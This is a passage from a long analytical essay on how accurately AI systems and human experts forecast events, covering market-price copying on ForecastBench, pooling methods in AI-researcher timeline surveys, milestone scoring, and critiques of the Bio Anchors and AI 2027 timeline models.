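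Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that a two-year-old snapshot is no match for systems that keep improving. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The exercise included a group stage, so the complaint about working alone is overstated, but it lasted only nine days and left out the months of updating that superforecasters normally do.

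The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The closest thing to a current comparison is a live contest on Metaculus, described by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, with a p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals' lead had been 20 points. AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). So the finding of parity probably doesn't depend on the age of the human forecasts. But we can't tell from these results how much of the AI systems' accuracy comes from the crowds whose prices they can see.

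### How much of the score is the price

The institute itself raised this problem in October 2025. GPT-4.5 was then the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that copying works because markets are accurate, but that it reveals little about a model's ability.

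ForecastBench allows a more direct test because it runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs and found that the prices improved the typical score in 29 of the runs. The table shows these results alongside the two pass-through scores, with each index converted back to a Brier score.

| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
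|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price in the prompt, copied | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| The price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price, these models forecast little better than someone who knows nothing about the question. With it, they improve greatly, but they would still have done better to submit the price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no higher than a forecast that copies the price.

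The price probably helps so much because most of these models can't look up anything newer than their training data. It may be the only thing in the prompt that reflects last month's news. This makes 51.5 a poor guide to what a system with a search engine could do without the price, and 68.1 a poor guide to how well these models would answer a question that no market covers.

People often want AI forecasts for questions that have no market price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) cites ForecastBench, states that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and asks whether they could help choose policies. It doesn't mention the market prices shown to AI forecasters. ForecastBench's dataset questions are better evidence of whether AI could help with policy, since they have no price to copy. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters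 on those questions in the institute's preliminary results. But doing well on them depends on looking up data and working out base rates, and a policy choice may not allow either.

### Two possible winners among 527 entries

Dominus also tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

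The test behind the figure of 442 is slightly too strict. Dominus describes these entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the due-date price, because it uses ForecastBench's adjusted score. The due-date price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and its Brier score is about 0.008 better, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they were shown.

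Only two entries come close to showing an edge over the due-date price. Cassi beat it by 0.0220, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403 and a p-value of 0.004. The superforecaster median beat it by 0.0173, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354 and a p-value of 0.017. Either result would be significant if it were the only test.

With 527 tests, we should expect a couple of entries to beat the market by luck. Before the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might be exactly as good. If all 90 were, about 2.2 of them would still appear significantly better by chance, and two did. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false findings among the results that pass. A single winner would pass only if its p-value were below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, and two would pass together only if both p-values were below about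 0.0002. Cassi's p-value is 20 times that second threshold.

The correction has to treat winners and losers separately, as Dominus did, because it allows 5% of the results that pass to be false. A single list with 442 clear losers and two apparent winners would allow 22 false results, and both winners could be among them.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values still deserve attention because other people had named both entries before the analysis began. This is a good defence of the superforecasters' result, which is a single planned test because ForecastBench included them from the start as its human benchmark. It's a weaker defence of Cassi's result, because the institute picked Cassi from hundreds of entries for topping the leaderboard, with a score based partly on the same questions.

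Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Their interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, so it would take about 110 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.0173. The superforecasters probably do know something that the market doesn't, but one more round could easily change that conclusion.

### What the forecasts add to the price

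A forecaster can score worse than the price and still add useful information, so the pass-through score alone isn't enough to judge it. In June 2026, Vaticinus Research used the log-likelihood gain described earlier to estimate how much ForecastBench's entrants add to a regression that already contains the price. The gain is measured in nats, the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms.

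Across 25 rounds and more than 370,000 forecasts, the average AI model added about 0.001 nats, enough to raise the probability of the actual outcome from 50% to 50.05%. The figure didn't rise between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026. Individual superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in their one round, enough to raise it from 50% to 54.7%. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models subtracted 0.003. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so its size is very uncertain.

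Part of the human figure may also come from fresher news. In Vaticinus Research's data, the market's Brier score on those questions is 0.131 and the superforecaster median's is 0.087, an edge of 0.044. On almost the same questions, Dominus gets 0.100 for the market and 0.083 for the superforecasters, an edge of only 0.017. The likely reason is that Dominus used the price on the due date, while Vaticinus Research used the older one. The superforecasters had nine days to read news that came out after the older price, which may account for more than half of their apparent edge in Brier score. The 0.09 nats is probably too high for the same reason. Most of the AI models had no access to news, so they couldn't have gained in this way.

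Both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in the answer. Vaticinus Research's authors disclose that they build forecasting systems, and their business benefits if plain language models add nothing to a market price. They used public data and released their scripts, so anyone can check the result. Good Judgment's business benefits if humans stay ahead of AI. It says that AI models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but it concedes that the sample is small, and outsiders can't check the claim.

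Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanation for one forecast, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better in September 2025 by giving a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because an analyst who extremized the market price would have moved the same way without knowing anything about the central bank.

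### Systems that search for their own evidence

The near-zero estimate mostly describes models that answer from memory. There is better evidence for systems that do research. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater, which has an interest in beating markets. Several copies of a model each search the news and make a forecast, and another model then looks into their disagreements. The researchers ran a nearly ideal test on the market questions from the July 2024 round, with and without search and with and without the price. They blocked the largest prediction-market sites to keep the searches from finding the price.

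| Brier score (lower is better) | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price by itself scored 0.096. A model with the price but no search scored 0.103 and so fell short of copying. With search, the system beat the price by 0.011 without seeing it and by 0.021 after seeing it. The credit for beating the market therefore goes mainly to the search. (The best AI in the original ForecastBench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.107, would also have done better by copying.)

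Alur and colleagues found that search improved the system's score by 0.031 without the market price and by 0.028 with it. The benefits of search and the price therefore overlap by only 0.003, so most of what the system found wasn't in the price, at least on these 76 questions. The price alone does provide 42% of the improvement that search provides. But these figures support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that access to prices greatly reduces the effect of search because the price already summarises so much news.

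On a harder set of questions, the system was less accurate than the market. The set covered 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts made at five dates for each. The market scored 0.111 and the AI, which didn't see the price, scored 0.126 (lower is better). Combining the two was still more accurate than using the market alone.

Both tests used events that had already happened, so a search could turn up the answer, for example in an article that was updated later but kept its old date. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. Even this small share could affect the results, because one leaked result can settle a question and the margins over the market are small. A live test avoids the problem, but theirs covered only 64 markets. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research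 (*AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, 2026), notes that the researchers considered this too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) avoided leaks by asking only about events that had not yet happened. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news articles and market prices. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006, which is too close to show whether GPT-5 did better than a model that copied the market price.

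The study also simulated betting a dollar on every market, always on the side that was underpriced according to the model's forecast. GPT-5's bets returned 94 cents on average, and those of the other highlighted models returned less. This test is demanding because it requires a bet even when the forecast is close to the market price. Several models did beat the market when the event was still far off, but they fell behind in the last hours as traders reacted to news. About three quarters of the events were sports, so this pattern may not hold for politics or economics.

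A model may also have more to add in unusual markets. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied bets on which words company executives would say on calls with investors, a task that suits a language model. The researchers told the model to start from the market price and revise it using news and company documents. A cautious mixture of the price and the revised forecast consistently beat the price.

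Trading profits are relevant too, because nobody can make money by agreeing with the market. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on the exchange Kalshi. One of the developers behind a rival, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but it may be partly luck, since a few of all the people who have traded there would do spectacularly well by chance. Returns also depend on the size of the bets as well as the quality of the forecasts.

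ForecastBench's outside entries, many of which use research tools, provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Vaticinus Research found that they added 0.004 nats to the price, compared with 0.001 for the plain models, but the gain disappears if one round is left out.

### Why a forecast can resemble the price

A high correlation with the market price is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those. Suppose the price is 2% on a quarter of the questions, 98% on another quarter and 50% on the rest. A forecaster who matches the price on the first two groups, but answers either 40% or 60% when the price is 50%, will have a correlation of 0.98 with the price despite differing from it by ten points on half of the questions.

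GPT-4.5's exact matches are stronger evidence that it relied on the market price than its correlation of 0.994. The researchers knew that GPT-4.5 had seen the prices, but they usually don't know this about outside entries. One anonymous entry among the top 30 came within half a point of the market price on 67% of its questions. Dominus points out that it could have used the price in the question set, looked up a newer one, or arrived at similar numbers from the same news. Only a run without the price could distinguish between these explanations, and the teams behind such entries haven't published one.

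A forecaster who copies the market price on 90 questions and improves on it in the ten where they know better is doing what a client should want, even though their forecasts will correlate very highly with the market. The forecaster deserves credit only for the ten, because the other 90 forecasts came from the traders.

The same applies to people. All 90 market questions in the July 2024 human set came with the price, and the superforecasters used it. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their index of 75.6 therefore partly reflects the traders' work, and their margin over the price is the fair measure of what they added. That margin doesn't measure how well they would forecast without seeing a price. The institute could test this by hiding the prices from a randomly chosen half of the superforecasters in its next round, as it already does with its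 own models.

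## Surveys of experts on AI timelines and capabilities

Most expert forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work come from surveys of AI researchers. There is no outcome to score yet, but an analyst can process the same answers in different ways and see how much the forecast date changes. The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as winning at poker or folding laundry, and those answers can be used to test how accurately the researchers forecast.

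### From three answers to one year

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The survey was answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The best-known result is a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Deriving that year from the researchers' answers takes four steps.

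1. Each respondent gives three points. Half of them say how many years it will take until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The researchers clean the answers. They drop any set in which the probability falls as time passes, which is impossible, and they record "never" as 100 million years.
3. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. The curve supplies a probability for every year, including years that nobody asked about.
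4. For each year, they take the mean of everyone's probabilities. The mean reaches 50% in 2047.

The 2047 figure is therefore the year in which the average probability is 50%, not the average of the years that people named. An average of the years would be useless because a few extreme answers can dominate it. For a similar question about occupations, the mean number of years until a 50% chance was 784,000, and three "never" answers out of about 380 would be enough to produce that.

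### Changing one step at a time

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the analysis with different choices at each step. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years from the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, neither a more flexible curve that matches every answer exactly nor a better criterion for fitting the gamma curve changed the pooled forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

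The choice between pooling forecasts by mean or by median mattered much more. Suppose three people give an event a 2% chance of happening by 2050 and two give it 80%. The mean is 33% and the median is 2%. If the three give it a 98% chance of happening by 2100 and the two still give it 80%, the mean is 91% and the median is 98%. In every case Adamczewski examined, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, so it gave a narrower range of likely dates.

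| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median and flexible curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 shows how the mean can behave when people disagree completely. If a fifth of respondents gave a probability near zero for centuries, the mean couldn't rise much above 80% in that time, however certain everyone else was. The median doesn't depend on how far the doubters are from everyone else.

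Averaging log odds fails on these data because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled forecast zero. Adamczewski could make the method work only by capping extreme answers. To match the ordinary mean, the caps had to be roughly 10% and 90%, although the survey had explicitly asked half of the respondents about those two probabilities.

Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. That low confidence seems right, because without outcomes to check against, rerunning the analysis can show how much the headline result depends on the pooling rule, but not which rule is more accurate.

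### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

The survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The published 50% date was 2116, though Adamczewski's rerun, with nominally the same method, gives 2110. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2047, it is hard to see why it would take until 2116 for them to be able to do every occupation.

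The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered one should be much like the people who answered the other. They also assigned at random whether a respondent gave dates or probabilities. The median answers show both effects:

| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

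The two columns come from different people. In the first row, half of those who named a date put the 50% point within 20 years. If the other group was similar, its median probability for 20 years should have been 50%, but it was 30%.

In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared different kinds of respondent. Their results and Adamczewski's together let readers compare the effects of changing the respondents, the processing of their answers and the question.

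| Change | Effect on the 50% date |
|---|---|
| A different curve or way of fitting it | almost none |
| Researchers from the four newly added venues instead of the original two | about three months |
| Researchers who took their first degree in Asia instead of elsewhere | 11 years earlier |
| Asking for probabilities instead of dates | 17 years later |
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | 69 years later |

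The gap between 2047 and 2116 exists in the answers before anyone pools them, so no pooling rule can remove it. If the two dates should be the same, at least one group is wrong by decades, and the numbers don't show which. Adamczewski combined the groups to get 2073, which is right only if their errors cancel out. That date also depends on the weights. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight, but 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and only 774 the one about occupations, so giving each person equal weight would produce an earlier date.

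Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made people think of obstacles. Some may also have pictured companies actually replacing their staff, although both questions were explicitly limited to what was feasible. The next survey could test these explanations by varying one difference at a time, such as by asking half of the occupations group the main question first.

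Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the survey and found seven that reported the date for tasks, the date for occupations, or both. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The choice of which date to report affects the headline more than all the statistical choices about curves.

The survey is better evidence about changes in opinion. The 50% date for tasks was 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, with nearly the same questions and method. A flaw in the wording that affects both surveys equally can't explain that shift.

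### Scoring milestones that have not arrived

Checking the researchers' forecasts only for things AI can already do would make them look too cautious, as it would almost any group of forecasters. Suppose that perfectly calibrated experts give each of ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2033. By 2026, three have arrived, all at least seven years before their 50% date. The other seven may arrive long after 2033, but they aren't on the list yet.

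The remedy is to score every milestone, including those that have not arrived, by the probability the experts gave to its arrival by today. That probability was 30% for each milestone, so the three that arrived each have a squared error of 0.49 and the seven others 0.09, for a Brier score of 0.21. This is the best score anyone could expect without knowing which three would arrive.

Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in the first survey of the series, from 2016. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year. To allow for that year, Levermore scored the forecasts for five and a half years ahead in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Levermore judged that ten tasks had become feasible, while the experts had expected about nine.

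These data show how judging the forecasts only by AI's successes can mislead. Six of the ten tasks that AI had achieved had a 50% date of ten years after the survey, which on its own would suggest that the researchers' forecasts were too slow. But they had also given a chance of at least 50% to four tasks that AI had not achieved, including folding laundry as well as people do. The worst case was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Drawing straight lines between the survey's three points gives an 80% chance that AI would already have done this. In a similar survey from 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers moved the task's 50% date from 2020 to late 2022. Levermore judged that AI still hadn't achieved it in early 2023.

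The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore compared it with some altered versions of the same forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| As the experts gave it | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace. There is less evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the dates only once and seems to have drawn a bad shuffle, since the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27. Giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody knew in 2016 that AI would achieve 31% of the tasks. With only 32 tasks, the remaining advantage over a random order could be luck.

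Levermore also points out that the verdicts are partly subjective and gives a 90% range of 7 to 15 arrivals. The score is slightly rough because Levermore rounded the forecasts down to the nearest probability the survey asked about. Linear interpolation instead gives 0.22, so the rounding makes little difference.

A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum copy of Levermore's analysis, argues that the good result was a coincidence. The reader says the 2022 survey put several milestones five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had already reached. The early arrivals may be another case of the trap. Misjudging a milestone that had already arrived is different, because it is a mistake about what AI could do at the time of the survey, and waiting to see when the other milestones arrive won't change that.

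### Where some of the 2023 milestones stand

Scoring the 2023 survey requires the probability that it gave to each milestone by late 2026, about three years later. For several milestones the easiest figure to find is the 50% date. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, and the 50% date is *m* years away, the probability of arrival within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−t/m).

This is an approximation, but it is close to the survey's figures where we can check it. It implies an 11% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of them doing every occupation by 2037, while the survey gave 10% for both.

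| Milestone | 50% date | Approximate chance by late 2026 | Status in December 2026 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | 7% | reached | 0.86 |
| Invent and prove publishable theorems | 2045 | 9% | debatable | 0.83 or 0.01 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | 12% | not reached | 0.01 |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or earlier | at least 34% | reached | at most 0.44 |
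| Fine-tune an open-source language model | 2028 or earlier | at least 34% | reached | at most 0.44 |

Whether some of these milestones have been met depends on their exact wording. The mathematics milestone gives the AI a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and requires it to solve one without further human input. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. A critic could ask how much mathematicians guided that proof, but other results could also meet the milestone. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes how language models had already begun by August to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Of the survey's 39 tasks, this milestone had the latest 50% date.

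The researchers expected the theorem milestone five years sooner. It sounds easier, but it requires AI to come up with publishable theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". Solving problems that people have posed, even famous ones, isn't enough.

The remaining three are more straightforward. Coding agents can build a working payment site from a specification and can download and fine-tune a language model. No robot is publicly known to have wired a new house from a one-sentence instruction.

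These five tasks are too small a selection to grade the survey on, and most concern software or mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. A fair score would require judging the forecasts for all 39 tasks, including the physical ones. But the five do show that the researchers made at least one very large error, on the problem they thought hardest.

The headline forecast remains almost untested. By the same formula, a 50% date of 2047 implies about an 8% chance of machines being able to do every task by late 2026. They can't, so the squared error is 0.007. A forecaster with a 50% date of 2100 would have given about 3% and scored 0.001. A difference of 0.006 on a single question is practically no evidence of who is right.

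### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The surveys can't show whether other people would have done better, because only AI researchers answered them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology answered the same questions. The 169 participants also tried to change each other's minds.

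By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the scores:

- Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.
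- The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts.
- Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than replacing experts with superforecasters or vice versa. But a client who needed answers to only these 38 questions could have extrapolated trends instead of consulting either group. Mechanical rules like this had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

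The groups tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The institute reports the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students in which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
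| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The experts' average log score is equivalent to giving each actual outcome a 21% probability, compared with 7% for the superforecasters. But the four questions are closely related, and a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain the results on all of them. If the Olympiad question asked for a year, it also has the problem described above, because it could resolve this early only if AI won.

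Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but this may reflect a general optimism about their own field instead of better information about it. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

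The correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero, so accuracy did not indicate whom to believe about the distant future.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and newer surveys

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the institute's newer project, LEAP, which surveys the same experts repeatedly over three years. This avoids one weakness of the researcher surveys, in which different people answer each time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

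No accuracy scores for the panel seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040. One question that has effectively resolved asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis resolves it as "yes" however much the mathematicians helped, because substantial assistance from AI is enough. The researcher survey's question required AI to work alone, so the two probabilities aren't comparable, even though the proof bears on both.

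The next clear test comes at the end of December. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI completes 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. Because these forecasts are so close, the result will test the panel as a whole but provide almost no evidence about which group is better.

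The panel has also had a problem with its questions. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out that the question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the progress. The share of people who will choose an answer isn't the probability that the answer is right. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. A better method of averaging such answers wouldn't turn them into probabilities of rapid progress.

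An earlier study by the institute found an even larger effect of wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique of the panel, reports that the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues mention the same research as a warning about their own survey, and note that the "1 in X" version also showed people the odds of some rare events.

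Forecasters did better in a survey about AI progress during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in the 2023 survey did.

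This is some evidence in favour of people with short timelines, but it doesn't show that they forecast better than the tournament's participants, because they predicted one year ahead instead of three and had already seen the rapid progress of 2023 and 2024.

The different results also make it risky to correct new forecasts for past errors. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute describes the panel's median predictions for AI benchmarks as low and notes that experts and superforecasters have underestimated such scores before. An analyst might raise the new predictions to compensate. That correction would have improved the tournament's benchmark forecasts but worsened those in the 2025 survey. Its size would be another input based on judgement, and so far only a handful of resolved questions could justify it.

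## AI timeline models built on judged parameters

The people in these surveys gave a date or a probability directly. Other forecasters build a model of AI progress, estimate each of its parameters and use it to calculate a date. They can measure some of the parameters, but others are best guesses, much like the flexibility scores that experts gave Bueno de Mesquita. The main events these models predict haven't happened yet, so there is no final accuracy score to divide between the inputs and the method. An analyst can still test how much the date depends on data, on guesses and on the model's structure, and can score the predictions that have already come due.

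### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI would become able to transform the economy. The forecast, which has three parts, was the landmark of its kind in the early 2020s.

- *Data.* Cotra used the computation that went into training existing models, past trends in the price of computing, and a study of image classifiers. In that study, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months.
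- *Judged parameters.* Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of a human brain. She also guessed that algorithms for transformative AI would improve more slowly than those for image classifiers.
- *Structure.* Developers can afford more computation every year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go further. The forecast date is when this "effective compute" reaches the amount required.

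Bio Anchors gave a median date in the 2050s, which now looks too late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this mainly to one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3.0 times. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

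A simplified version of the model shows how much each error matters. Suppose effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) and its growth rate stays constant.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth factor | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Corrected for computation only | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Corrected for algorithms only | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 |

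Correcting the estimate for algorithms moves the forecast date 8.5 years earlier, and correcting the estimate for computation moves it 3.7 years earlier, though correcting both moves it only 9.9 years. A tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by less than two years, so the stranger biological guesses made little difference. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible guess barely changes the result.

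*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* takes the opposite view, that estimating the required computation is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this until transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2032, the simplified model needed only better growth rates. A 2027 arrival would mean that the requirement of 12 orders of magnitude was also much too high, since seven years of growth at the corrected rate would have supplied about 7.

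There is some evidence that the structure of Cotra's model was sound. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and got a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten points out that this matches current expectations. But those expectations are themselves forecasts, and they aren't independent of Cotra's work, since Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of one of the best-known recent forecasts, has praised her model and reportedly built on it.

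Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model, and she let readers change the parameters. But the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, partly because it used single numbers for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range for that rate would have produced a wider range of dates and shown that the rate deserved more research.

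### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake humans. The scenario came with several models, and critics have concentrated on one that forecasts when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The data are METR's *time horizons*, such as the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon). AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* sets out the main judged parameters:

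- The time horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months.
- There was a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. In the remaining cases their pace would stay constant.
- AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1, which would rise to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. The 8.5 is the estimate of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers.

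Somebody also had to judge how long a task an AI must manage to count as a superhuman coder. In the model's structure, the horizon (the length of task AI can manage) grows until it reaches that length, and faster research speeds up the growth. The program repeats the calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges, which gives a spread of dates.

### Changing one input at a time

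Suppose that AI can now do 2-hour tasks and the goal is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes log₂(167/2) = 6.4 doublings. If every doubling takes 6 months, AI will get there in 38 months. If the first takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the wait for *n* doublings is

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1,

which comes to 29 months. The next table changes only the starting length.

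| AI can now do tasks of | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 38 months | 29 months |
| 1 hour | 44 months | 32 months |
| 1 second | 115 months | 52 months |

Halving the starting length always adds 6 months to the steady forecast. It adds only 3 months to the accelerating one, because the extra doubling comes at the end, when doublings are fast. The more doublings remain, the smaller the delay. The accelerating forecast can never exceed 60 months, however little AI can do today.

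In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) pointed out that the accelerating version of the superhuman-coder model reaches an infinite time horizon on the same date whatever the present horizon is. The latest measurement therefore hardly affects the result, which is alarming in a forecast that seems to rest on METR's data. The date depends mainly on the current doubling time and on a guess that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

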